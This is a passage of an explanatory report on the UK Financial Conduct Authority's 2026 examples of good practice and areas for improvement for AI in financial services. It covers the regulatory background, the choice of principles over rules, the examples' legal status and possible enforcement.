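# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's examples of good and poor practice for AI in financial services (2026)

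## What did the FCA publish, and what do its terms mean?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* on 19 October 2026. The web page gives examples of where UK financial firms have managed artificial intelligence (AI) well and where they have fallen short. The FCA says the page is meant to "support the safe and responsible adoption" of AI in financial services. It took the examples from its contact with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, a set of programmes for working with firms on AI. The FCA's description of the page mentions two of these programmes. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and tools for early experiments. In AI Live Testing, the FCA works with firms as they test AI systems that are ready,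 or nearly ready, for real use.

The trade publication FOW (2026) had reported in June that the FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice on AI governance and controls. The finished page is broader than that. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas:

- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers;
- governance and accountability;
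- operational resilience.

According to EconoTimes' news report *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), these headings cover topics such as testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility, and preparing for service disruptions. The report adds that the FCA's examples introduce no new requirements.

The FCA modified the page on 1 December 2026. The page's data record when the change was made but not what it was, and it could be anything from a repaired link to a new example. The Latham & Watkins briefing dates from 30 October and the EconoTimes report from the day of publication, so both describe the page before that change.

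The intended readers are financial firms that use AI. According to Latham & Watkins, these firms wanted the page because, although they welcomed the FCA's position that it would not write AI-specific rules, they found it hard to work out how the existing rules apply to AI in new and untested situations. Other FCA material from the same autumn has a wider audience. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also addressed providers of general-purpose AI tools in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), which she gave at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series on the day the page was published. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a separate page dated 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

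### "Good practice" and "areas for improvement"

The FCA lists the October publication on its website under "Good and poor practice", a type of document it uses often. For these documents, the FCA looks at how a number of firms carry out a task that its rules already require. It then publishes what the better and weaker firms did, and leaves other firms to compare themselves with both. *Regulatory fees and levies*, an FCA bulletin, explains that the examples from a review of how firms assess risk are meant "to help firms reflect" on how they meet the existing requirements.

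The FCA used the same format on 27 July 2026, when it published findings, not specific to AI, on how firms check whether their customers are getting good results. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that the FCA gave examples of good and poor practice and said it expects a proportionate approach from firms of every size. A small firm may track a short list of indicators, provided it can show how it finds and deals with harm to customers. Such examples describe ways of meeting a requirement, and a firm of a different size may reasonably meet it another way.

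Some of these publications call the negative examples "poor practice". Others, including the October publication, call them "areas for improvement". For example, NPA's *FCA News and publication alerts* (2026), a trade body's July digest, lists an FCA page titled "Products and services: good practice and areas for improvement". Financial Institutions News describes an earlier FCA review that shows what tends to go under each label. Good practice included assessing customers' vulnerability at set decision points, such as when they joined, renewed or fell into arrears. Areas for improvement included waiting for vulnerable customers to come forward, and running initiatives with no evidence of what had changed as a result.

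The FCA seems to use "area for improvement" and "poor practice" interchangeably. In its short description of the October publication, it calls the contents "examples of good and poor practice". "Area for improvement" is the milder phrase, but there is little to suggest that it refers to something less serious.

The FCA's examples concern how firms manage AI, including how they test results, assign responsibility and prepare for disruption. A firm could do these things well or badly with the same chatbot. The headline of a Compliance Week article, Prickett's *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (2026), is also misleading because it suggests a list of things that firms should and should not do with AI.

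### The FCA and the PRA

Two regulators supervise most large UK financial firms. The FCA oversees conduct, meaning how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, meaning whether they have the money and controls to survive losses and keep their promises. If a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, the FCA is concerned with whether applicants get fair treatment and suitable loans, while the PRA is concerned with whether errors in the model could cause enough bad lending to threaten the bank's own safety.

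The FCA is also the prudential supervisor of "solo-regulated" firms, meaning those that the PRA does not supervise, according to a table of the regulators' mandates by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A typical mortgage broker or financial adviser therefore answers to the FCA for both conduct and prudential matters, while a bank or an insurer answers to both regulators.

The FCA's October publication is not a full account of what a bank's regulators expect of its AI. Addleshaw Goddard count five bodies that produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate, legal tools and audience. The FCA and the Bank of England do work together on the subject, and were about to publish a joint survey of firms' use of AI when the October publication appeared.

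### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules on how firms treat retail customers, who are mostly private individuals. It has applied since July 2023 and has three layers. The first is a single principle, that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for these customers. The second is a set of three "cross-cutting" rules, which apply to everything a firm does in its retail business. The firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. Good faith here means honesty and fair and open dealing, according to *The FCA's approach to AI* by the accountancy firm Buzzacott.

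The bottom layer consists of four outcomes, which are the most concrete part of the Duty:

- Products and services: a firm designs a product for an identified group of customers and sells it to people in that group.
- Price and value: what the customer pays is reasonable in relation to the benefits.
- Consumer understanding: communications give customers the information they need, at the right time and in a form they can follow.
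- Consumer support: customers can get help, complain, switch or cancel without unreasonable obstacles.

Although none of this mentions AI, the Duty applies to it because the Duty covers results for customers, whatever a firm uses to produce them. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) lists the areas where the Duty applies to AI use: product design, distribution, pricing, eligibility and creditworthiness, servicing, and communications. The law firm advises testing AI outputs in each area for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm.

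A vulnerable customer is one whose circumstances, such as illness or debt, make harm more likely if a firm does not take care. The FCA's guidance groups these circumstances under health, life events (such as bereavement or redundancy), low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability (such as poor literacy or little confidence with money). Vulnerability is often temporary, and customers often do not mention it. This makes it difficult for an automated system to handle, because the system may have no information about it.

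### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) makes named senior people answerable for parts of a firm's business. A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before taking up the role, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can take action against the manager personally. The certification part covers people below that level whose jobs could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm, rather than the regulator, certifies that they are fit for the work.

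The regime matters for AI because someone has to answer for a decision even when software made it. Buzzacott describes the regime's emphasis on senior managers' accountability as relevant to using AI safely and responsibly.

### Operational resilience

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to its services. The FCA assumes in its rules that some disruption will happen. A firm covered by these rules must identify its important business services, such as paying claims or letting customers withdraw cash. It must then set the maximum tolerable disruption to each service and make sure it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances.

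These rules are in chapter 15A of SYSC, the part of the FCA's rulebook on firms' systems and controls. Buzzacott also points to other SYSC chapters that are relevant to AI: chapter 4 on general organisation, chapter 7 on risk controls, and chapters 8 and 13 on outsourcing and operational risk. The outsourcing provisions matter because many firms buy their AI from other companies. According to EconoTimes, the FCA's position is that firms remain responsible for AI services supplied by third parties.

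### What "AI" covers in a financial firm

The word "AI" in the October publication's title covers systems that have little in common. A bank may use one model to score each card payment for signs of fraud and another to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay. An insurer may use AI to sort incoming claims or estimate repair costs from photographs. Many firms use chatbots to answer customers' questions.

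Such systems can both help and harm customers. In *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms*, the law firm Bird & Bird says a chatbot can help customers understand a product, while bias in an AI risk assessment can shut some of them out of the market.

Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, commented on the October publication the day it appeared. He told Actuarial Post that AI now affects insurers' functions "across the full spectrum of front and back office". He said each use carries its own type of risk, so a firm has to distinguish these risks in its governance and set controls for each. For example, a customer notices within minutes when a fraud model wrongly blocks a payment, but a pricing model that overcharges one group of customers may go unnoticed for years.

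A predictive model uses past data to estimate a number or a category, such as the chance that a borrower will miss a payment. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to a request, as when a chatbot answers a question about pension charges. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human direction, for example by finding a better savings account, opening it and moving the money.

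In practice the categories overlap. The same language model can answer questions in a chatbot and, once a firm connects it to payment systems, work as an agent. The difference is what the system can do without a person's approval, which affects all three areas in the October publication. The law firm TLT commented on the FCA's 2026 review of the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. In it, Tamara Raoufi, a legal director at the firm, argued that accountability becomes harder to determine and more important to get right as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

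## Why did the FCA publish examples instead of new rules?

The FCA had decided against AI-specific rules well before it published the October examples. When it asked the industry about AI in 2022, most respondents wanted to keep the existing rules, and many asked for practical help in applying them. In January 2026 a committee of MPs concluded that firms still lacked that help and asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year. The FCA still opposed AI-specific rules but promised to publish examples.

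### The 2022 discussion paper and the replies

The Bank of England and the FCA published *DP5/22*, a discussion paper on AI and machine learning, in October 2022. Regulators use discussion papers to ask questions before they have any proposals. In this one, the Bank and the FCA asked whether their rulebooks should define AI, whether firms should give a senior manager a new responsibility for it, and how to clarify the existing rules.

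The regulators summarised the 54 replies a year later, in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). The replies came from regulated firms, trade bodies and non-financial businesses, so they are much better evidence of what businesses wanted than of what customers wanted. The regulators made no proposals in the summary and did not indicate what they would do next.

Most respondents opposed putting a definition of AI in the rulebooks. They thought it could soon become outdated, cover too much or too little, and encourage firms to exploit its boundaries. It could also conflict with the regulators' "technology-neutral" approach, in which the same rule applies whatever tools a firm uses. A rule that applies only to AI would need a definition of AI. For example, two insurers might overcharge the same group of customers, one using a conventional statistical formula to set prices and the other using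 machine learning. A rule for AI might apply only to the second insurer, although the harm is the same.

A minority favoured a definition because it might stop firms from misreading the requirements or applying them inconsistently. Others said it depended on whether the regulators wrote AI-specific rules, because firms would then need a definition to know which systems those rules covered.

Many respondents who supported the existing framework still found parts of it unclear. Several asked what bias and fairness mean for an AI model under the Equality Act 2010 and the Consumer Duty. Others wanted to know how well a firm must be able to explain a model's output, who in the firm is accountable for it, and how the rules apply when the model comes from a supplier.

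Fairness was a particular problem. Respondents named several statistical measures of it, and some pointed out that each relies on a different concept of fairness. One measure, demographic parity, requires a lender's model to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Another, equalised odds, requires the model to have the same approval rate in each group among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 60 out of 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 people from the first group and 60 from the second, so it would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity. The Consumer Duty prescribes neither measure, so the lender has to choose one and be ready to defend the choice.

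Some respondents asked for practical guidance with case studies. They also suggested "live" guidance that the regulators would update from time to time, with examples of best practice. One respondent pointed to Singapore, where the financial regulator had published studies of how individual organisations put its AI principles into practice, including the obstacles they met at first. The FCA's October publication, three years later, is close to what these respondents suggested.

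### The AI Update and Rathi's statement

The FCA first set out its position in full in its AI Update of 22 April 2024. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, the FCA wrote the Update in response to the government's white paper on AI and its later guidance for regulators. The government had chosen five broad principles for regulators to apply in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. The Bank of England and the PRA wrote to ministers about their own approach on the same day as the Update.

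According to Bird & Bird, the FCA described itself in the Update as a "technology-agnostic" regulator that focuses on principles and outcomes and does not usually require or ban particular technologies. It also explained how its existing framework, including the Consumer Duty and the SMCR, applies to AI. But a bank may know that the Consumer Duty covers its lending model and still not know how many customer groups to test the model on, or how often.

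According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA's position on rules has been consistent since the Update. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, restated it at the Financial Times Global Banking Summit on 3 December 2025 (dated in GRIP's *Rathi's "mark II" agenda*). His main reason for avoiding AI-specific rules was that "the frontier of that technology is moving every three to six months" (Starling Insights, *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach*, 2025). He cited the EU, which had recently paused parts of its AI Act, as a warning about detailed rules that quickly become outdated. Gerace's *UK financial watchdog to hold off on AI rules, Rathi says* (2025) reports more bluntly that he claimed the EU had moved too early.

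Rathi also gave an economic reason for the FCA's approach, linking it to the UK's weak productivity. He told firms to "go and innovate" and promised that the FCA would not pursue them every time something went wrong. The law firm BCLP's briefing *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) adds that he reserved intervention for "egregious failures that are not dealt with", and notes that the government had asked regulators to take account of its priority for growth.

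The argument that AI changes too quickly for new rules is strongest against rules that name a technique or set a technical threshold. It is weaker against, for example, a rule requiring firms to record every automated lending decision, because a new model every few months would not make that rule obsolete. The EU comparison is also inconclusive, because legislators may pause a law to give firms and authorities more time to prepare, even if its contents are still sound.

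Rathi has made a more limited version of the argument elsewhere. According to Corporate Adviser's *Nikhil Rathi*, he said that "in some areas, we will still need detailed rules", while in others traditional rule-making would no longer work. His example of slow law-making was the legislation on "buy now, pay later" credit, which took about six years to come into force. That example is mainly about legislation, whereas the FCA can make its own rules within the powers Parliament has given it, normally after a consultation that takes months.

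### The Treasury Committee's report

The Treasury Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. It opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025 and published its findings in its *15th Report* on 20 January 2026. The MPs said the regulators were "not doing enough" to manage the risks of AI and were exposing the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. They described the regulators' approach as "wait and see".

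The inquiry had evidence that AI was already widely used, and BCLP describe several of the cases. NatWest's digital assistant, Cora, handled more than 11 million customer interactions in 2024. Zurich's UK insurance business used AI to extract data and send emails to the right people. In the Lloyd's insurance market, AI sorted and scored requests for cover, but human underwriters remained central to the decisions.

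Jessica Rusu of the FCA told the MPs that the regulator did not intend to introduce prescriptive AI rules, and she described strong demand for its AI programmes. The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* gives her figures for 2025, when 132 firms had applied to the Supercharged Sandbox and about 50 to AI Live Testing. Many firms seem to have wanted the FCA's help, though some may have applied to the Sandbox mainly for its computing power.

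When the MPs asked whether the current framework dealt adequately with bias and dependence on suppliers, the FCA acknowledged that these were "live issues". According to BCLP, the FCA also indicated that guidance on audit trails and human involvement in AI decisions was likely in 2026. It was therefore already considering explaining its rules further before the Committee reported.

The Committee concluded that banks had "little practical clarity" about how the current rules applied, and it urged the FCA to publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the guidance was to cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers should know about the AI systems they oversee. The law firm HFW describes the second subject as senior managers' accountability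 under the SMCR for harm caused through AI. The Committee made separate recommendations on stress tests and major technology suppliers.

The MPs asked the FCA to explain its existing rules, a much smaller request than an AI rulebook, so a body that opposed new regulation could welcome their report. Matthew Connell, policy director of the Personal Finance Society (PFS), a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed it two days after it came out. He said it highlighted key risks, but that firms could address them through good governance and processes, without AI-specific regulation (PFS, 2026).

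### The FCA's response

The Treasury Committee cannot give the regulators orders, but they had to answer its report in public. It published their replies on 16 April in its *7th Special Report* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). The FCA said its rules on conduct, governance, systems and controls, and consumer protection already covered AI.

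The FCA also wrote that its approach had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance", according to Computer Weekly, and said the groundbreaking nature of the technology demanded this. In the same reply, as summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to a year of extensive contact with industry, the Supercharged Sandbox and the AI Update, and said the Mills Review would add to its evidence.

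The FCA did, however, promise to share examples of how firms use AI well. This partly met the Committee's recommendation for comprehensive guidance, which would have to address difficult questions even if no firm had solved them. Examples can cover only what the FCA has seen firms do. If no firm has found a good way to explain a complex lending model to a rejected applicant, for instance, the FCA has no good practice to publish.

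Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, did not sound reassured. She said recent advances in AI showed how fast the technology was moving, and that it had never been more important for those responsible for financial stability to be proactive.

### How the FCA prepared the examples

The FCA collected material through its AI Input Zone, an online survey launched in November 2024 as part of the AI Lab. The first round was open to a broad range of financial firms. According to an earlier version of its *AI Lab* page, the FCA particularly wanted to hear from small firms, typically those with fewer than 100 employees, in a later round that closed on 30 January 2026.

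The FCA reopened the survey on 14 May 2026, this time specifically to prepare a publication on good and poor practice. It closed on 19 June. The current version of the FCA's *AI Lab* page lists what the FCA asked for:

- examples of what respondents had seen or done to develop or deploy AI safely and responsibly;
- anything that had stopped them from doing so;
- topics they wanted the publication to address.

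The second request was the most likely to reveal whether the rules were holding firms back. According to Simmonds, in *FCA opens “AI Input Zone” and asks for contributions*, the FCA wanted detailed examples and said it would anonymise them before publication. Anonymity gives firms a reason to be frank about their mistakes.

On 8 June, with 11 days left, Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, explained the plan in an FCA blog post. He repeated that there would be no new regulations for AI and said the FCA was discussing four topics with firms: how they oversee AI, how they test models and monitor results, how they treat customers fairly, and how they explain decisions made with AI. He asked firms what was working well, where they were struggling, and where they needed more clarity. Henrike Mueller, who leads AI Live Testing, wrote on LinkedIn that the publication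 had to "answer the most urgent questions", FOW reported.

Smith's four topics do not quite match the three headings of the October publication. Oversight, testing and fair treatment fit easily under governance and the Consumer Duty. Explaining AI decisions has no heading of its own but could fall under either. Operational resilience is a heading but was not on Smith's list. Its addition may reflect events that spring. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model found software vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for decades, and UK banks met regulators to discuss it. In May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA issued a joint statement on AI and cyber resilience.

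The FCA had also used the format as recently as May, when it published good and poor practice from a review of how more than 150 firms comply with financial sanctions. Its supervisors and the industry therefore already knew the format when the FCA used it for AI.

### Principles or specific rules?

One argument for principles is that they still apply when technology changes. A rule requiring firms to avoid foreseeable harm to customers applied to statistical credit scores, applies to chatbots, and will apply to whatever replaces them. Respondents in *FS2/23* also said that principles let a firm adapt its controls to each use of AI. For example, a tool that sorts internal emails does not need the same checks as one that refuses loans.

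Another argument against new rules is that they would duplicate existing ones, since many of the risks respondents saw in AI also exist without it. People can discriminate when they approve loans, and ordinary software can fail. If the FCA wrote a separate AI rule on fair lending, banks would have to work out how it fitted with the existing rule. One respondent noted that regulation of AI in finance was already extensive. International firms were also concerned that detailed UK rules might conflict with detailed rules elsewhere.

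The main drawback of principles is uncertainty. A bank can spend months developing a model that its compliance department then refuses to approve because nobody knows what testing the FCA would consider adequate. *Navigating the new regulatory momentum*, by the law firm Freshfields, offers some evidence that this happens. It summarises the 67 responses to the FCA's 2025 paper on AI Live Testing. Respondents supported the programme partly because it could reduce the regulatory uncertainty that often stalls AI projects. They included AI companies and others with an interest in faster adoption, so they may have overstated the problem.

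The adoption figures do not show whether unclear rules held firms back. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 75% of firms were already using AI and another 10% planned to within three years, so the lack of AI rules had clearly not stopped most firms from starting. However, most of the uses were of low importance to the firm, and BCLP wrote a year later that firms still used AI mainly outside core banking and trading decisions. Unclear rules could explain this pattern, since firms would be most cautious where a mistake could bring regulatory action. But errors in those uses also do the most damage, so firms would be cautious there even if the rules were perfectly clear.

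Principles can also lead lenders to treat customers unevenly. One lender may test its model for demographic parity and another for equalised odds, each believing it has complied with the Consumer Duty. A customer might then get a loan from one and be refused by the other because of a choice neither has disclosed. A specific rule could make lenders use the same measure, but the FCA would have to decide which idea of fairness was right for every kind of loan.

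Both broad principles and detailed rules can be difficult for small firms. Respondents to *FS2/23* said that uncertainty affects these firms disproportionately. A small broker that can't pay lawyers to interpret a broad principle, as a large bank can, may decide not to use an AI tool. But detailed rules bring compliance costs, which are also harder for a small firm to absorb. Many respondents therefore wanted clear expectations but warned against overly prescriptive rules.

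The industry disagreed about how much clarification it wanted. Most respondents wanted guidance on what the SMCR's "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach mean for AI, provided it was practical. Others opposed more guidance, and three warned that it could duplicate or confuse what already existed. Most respondents opposed creating a new senior management responsibility for AI, but a minority thought it would give firms a stronger incentive to hold someone accountable.

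Some of the uncertainty was also outside the FCA's control. Several respondents said the real barrier was data protection law, which one read as effectively banning automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces that law, so neither an FCA rule nor an FCA example could have settled the point.

Examples are a compromise between these positions. They give a compliance department something concrete to compare its plans with, and the FCA can add to them without changing a rule. They help less when a firm's system is unlike any of those described. Some lawyers doubt that the FCA will stop at examples. *Busy Week for AI* (2026), which the law firm Cooley wrote while the Input Zone was open, called the FCA's evidence-gathering "a likely precursor to more formal guidance or rules".

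## Must firms follow the examples?

Firms do not have to follow the FCA's examples of good practice, because the October publication creates no legal duties. But the rules behind the examples, such as the Consumer Duty, are binding, and the FCA can use an example as evidence that a firm broke one of them.

### Laws, rules, guidance and examples

Acts of Parliament have the most legal force. The main one for the FCA is the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 137A, which Parliament added through the Financial Services Act 2012, lets the FCA make rules for authorised firms where these appear "necessary or expedient" to advance its operational objectives. Those objectives are to protect consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and to promote competition. The power is wide enough that the FCA could probably have made rules on AI without a new Act.

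Firms must obey the rules in the FCA's Handbook. The FCA's *Reader's Guide* explains that the FCA's Board makes these rules through legal documents called instruments. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can take action, and for some rules a customer can also sue for damages. When the FCA introduced the Consumer Duty, it excluded breaches of the Duty from such claims.

Formal guidance, which the FCA gives under section 139A of the 2000 Act, has less force. *Status of guidance*, a section of the FCA's Handbook, describes one set of this guidance as the FCA's own views, which do not bind the courts, although a judge may find them persuasive in some disputes. Guidance and rules often appear on the same page of the Handbook, which marks guidance with a G and rules with an R.

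The last category is supporting materials, the FCA's term for speeches, letters to chief executives, and case studies of good or bad practice. A chapter of the FCA's enforcement guide, *Other matters relevant to enforcement investigations* (2025), sets out its policy on them. Like formal guidance, these materials are not binding. They are meant to illustrate "ways (but not the only ways)" of complying with the rules.

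The October publication belongs with the supporting materials, since it consists of examples and, as EconoTimes reported, introduces no new requirements. This is consistent with the FCA's earlier AI publications. In Addleshaw Goddard's table of regulators' AI material, the FCA's entry under legal force begins "No new AI rules. Existing rules apply".

### Is "guidance" the right word?

Many commentators call the October publication "guidance". The word appears in the headline of Latham & Watkins' briefing in LawFuel and in a report in the trade magazine Insurance Post the day after publication, O'Hanlon (2026), *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. The description is fair in everyday English, since firms can use the examples to guide their own work, but it is harder to settle whether the publication is guidance in the legal sense.

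Section 139A, in the chapter of the Act titled *Guidance* (2024), defines guidance broadly, including any recommendations the FCA makes to regulated firms generally. Section 139B, in *Rules and Guidance* (2020), defines "general guidance" as written guidance under section 139A that the FCA gives to firms generally or to a class of them and intends to have continuing effect. The October publication is in writing and addresses firms generally. The FCA also seems to intend it to have continuing effect, as it modified the page six weeks after publishing it. It is unclear whether describing what some firms did well or badly amounts to a recommendation, but calling a practice an "area for improvement" comes close to advising firms against it.

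The procedure suggests that the FCA did not intend the examples as formal guidance. The Act normally requires the FCA to consult before it gives guidance on its rules to firms generally, and the FCA must notify the Treasury when it gives general guidance. The AI Input Zone collected examples and opinions, but there is no sign that the FCA consulted on a draft. By contrast, its Board used a formal instrument under section 139A to amend the enforcement guide in July. The FCA's *Enforcement Guide (Amendment) Instrument 2026* (2026) even covers changes that appear to be as small as reformatting the term "market abuse".

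The FCA drew the same distinction in September, when it published a web page on how advanced AI may affect firms' cyber resilience. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the page summarised what firms had told the FCA and introduced no new "rules, guidance or regulatory expectations". But the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that the FCA also said firms should strengthen their guardrails, human oversight and senior accountability. Many firms would treat that as a recommendation, even if the FCA does not call it one.

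"Supporting material" is therefore the more accurate term for the October publication, though a court might not agree. The choice of term has little effect on enforcement, because the FCA's policy treats guidance and supporting materials alike. It matters more for how the FCA writes such documents. A firm that sees the word "guidance" may assume that the industry could comment on the wording, but here the industry seems to have commented only on what the FCA should cover.

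### How an example can count against a firm

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to approve loans, and its FCA supervisor asks it to compare its testing with the October examples. The lender is free to reject the examples, but it cannot ignore the request, because a binding FCA principle requires firms to be open and cooperative with their regulators. The lender discovers that it checks the model's overall accuracy but never compares results across customer groups, a topic the October publication covers. It records the gap and assigns someone to close it. A year later the gap is still open, and the FCA finds that the model has been refusing older applicants who could have afforded their loans.

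The FCA could not penalise the lender for failing to follow an example. It would have to show that the lender broke a rule, such as the Consumer Duty's requirement to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The FCA could use the published example to help show that the harm was foreseeable, and the lender's own record to show that the lender foresaw it.

The lender would still have a defence if it had protected customers in another way, for example by having trained staff review every refusal. The FCA accepts that if a firm has complied with the rules, "it does not matter" whether it has also complied with other FCA material. But the lender would have to show that its alternative worked, and many firms will find it easier to copy the example. Firms may also feel obliged to follow the examples if supervisors use them as a checklist. During the Mills Review, the industry body TheCityUK told the FCA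 that some of its members saw value in "illustrative, non-binding" examples for specific uses of AI, while its other members wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems.

Firms may also worry about creating a written record. When a firm investigates its own problems and gives the FCA a report, the FCA will not agree to use the report only for supervision and not for enforcement. It would presumably treat a firm's comparison of its practices with the October examples the same way. The FCA cannot demand legally privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, so some firms may ask lawyers to oversee the comparison. But a firm cannot use its analysis to show that it manages AI well if it keeps that analysis secret.

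Law firms have generally advised keeping records. Ropes & Gray (2026) wrote in June that firms should be able to produce evidence of how their AI governance works in practice. After the examples came out, Latham & Watkins told firms to map each use of AI against the good and poor practices and to keep their approach under review. This is sensible advice for a firm that intends to fix what it finds. A firm that lists its problems but doesn't act on them may be in a worse position than if it had never looked, although not looking could itself be a failure of risk management.

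### The FCA's policy on using examples in enforcement

In its enforcement guide, the FCA lists five ways in which it may use guidance and supporting materials in a case:

- to help assess whether a firm could reasonably have understood or predicted at the time that its conduct fell short;
- to explain the regulatory context;
- to help judge how serious the breaches were;
- to consider a firm's defence that the FCA is applying standards retrospectively;
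- as part of statements by experts or supervisors about the standards at the time.

The list is not exhaustive, and the weight of an example depends on the case. FCA executives or the Regulatory Decisions Committee (an FCA committee separate from the investigators) may decide the case. If the firm challenges the outcome, an independent tribunal may decide instead.

Several of these uses depend on dates. The FCA says it will not judge past conduct by later, higher standards, and will act only if a firm could have determined at the time that it was falling short. A lender that failed to test its model across customer groups in 2024 could argue that the FCA had not yet described such testing as good practice. That argument is weaker from 19 October 2026. Because of the change to the page on 1 December, a dispute could also depend on which version was online when a firm made its decision, so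 it would help firms to keep dated copies.

The policy offers firms some protection too. Until June 2025, the FCA said in its enforcement guide that it would not act against someone it considered to have followed what it had said. The current guide still refers to the provision behind that assurance, which is in a separate manual on decisions and penalties. A firm that closely follows an example of good practice can therefore expect some credit, but how much is uncertain because a short, anonymised example leaves out details that may explain why the practice worked.

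The old guide also said there was no presumption that departing from guidance indicates a breach. The equivalent section of the new guide leaves that sentence out. This probably makes little legal difference, because the FCA still has to prove that a firm broke a rule, but firms can no longer quote a sentence that was useful to them.

A firm cannot rely on the absence of an example, because the FCA may take action in areas where it has published nothing, sometimes on the basis of its broad principles alone.

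### What the FCA can do

The FCA deals with firms mostly through supervision, which means it asks questions, reviews the answers and tells firms what to fix. If that fails, or the problem is serious, it can take stronger action.

| Tool | What it does | How the FCA might use it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Requires a firm to produce documents or answer questions | Obtain a lender's test results for each customer group |
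| Skilled person review | An independent expert examines part of the firm and reports to the FCA, usually at the firm's expense | Have a specialist check how a chatbot treats complaints |
| Restriction on business | Limits what a firm may do, or requires it to take certain steps | Stop a firm from using a faulty model for new customers |
| Fine or public censure | Penalises a breach with a payment or a published statement | Penalise an insurer that ignored known errors in its pricing |
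| Action against individuals | Fines people or bans them from working in the industry | Act against a manager who took no reasonable steps to prevent a breach |
| Injunction or restitution | Stops a breach through a court order, or makes a firm repay those who lost money | Return money to customers whom a model overcharged |

The FCA does not have to use these tools in order. A restriction can protect customers quickly during an investigation that may take years. Skilled person reviews may be especially useful for AI because supervisors often lack the time or specialist knowledge to examine a complex model themselves. The FCA says it can still require a skilled person's report or open an investigation when a firm has already commissioned its own review, although it may take the firm's openness into account.

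A firm can also settle. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA issues updated Enforcement Information Guide* (2025) lists early resolution among the main subjects of the FCA's guide for firms and individuals under investigation.

### Is a crackdown coming?

Some lawyers think so. They warned in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* in October that the FCA was ready to take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. Latham & Watkins predicted only that supervisors would look more closely at how firms use AI.

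The FCA helps firms experiment with AI through its AI Lab. BCLP reported that in December 2025 the regulator's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it would intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". Cormac Bradley of Broadstone told Actuarial Post that the findings in the October publication were a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass", but also said the regulator was rightly keen to encourage innovation.

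These positions are compatible if more supervision comes first and enforcement remains rare. Rathi's description does not cover a firm that finds a serious problem, tells the FCA and fixes it, but it may cover one that records the problem and leaves it for a year. His remarks also predate the October findings and, like the examples, do not bind the FCA. Law firms have a commercial interest in warning about enforcement, because financial firms that fear it buy legal advice. The prediction of closer supervision is more convincing than the prediction of enforcement, because FCA supervisors can now ask firms about a published set of examples.

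No published FCA enforcement case appears to have centred on a firm's use of AI. Legal commentary from July 2025 discussed only what such actions "might look like" (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025), and the Law360 article still described the crackdown as something to come. The FCA would not need an AI rule to bring such a case, as its cases involving more conventional software show. In May 2024 it fined Citigroup's London trading business £27.8 million over weak controls on its trading systems, after a trader's input error led to the accidental sale of $1.4 billion of shares. The lack of AI cases is weak evidence that firms have behaved well, because the FCA usually investigates in private and a case that began this year might not become public until 2028 or later.

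## What evidence are the examples based on?

The FCA drew its examples from engagement with industry, supervisory work and the AI Lab. All three involve contact with real firms, so the examples are reasonable evidence that some firms work in these ways. They are much weaker evidence of how common each practice is or whether it protects customers.

### Industry engagement

Industry engagement is the FCA's contact with firms and other organisations that is not part of supervising them. For the October publication, it included the AI Input Zone survey. According to the law firm Linklaters, participants at the AI Sprint, an FCA event in early 2025, discussed where the FCA could explain how existing rules apply to AI, including rules on accountability, bias and outsourcing. FOW reports that the FCA has since added AI Spotlight, a programme that shows how firms are experimenting with AI, and events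 on the problems smaller firms face.

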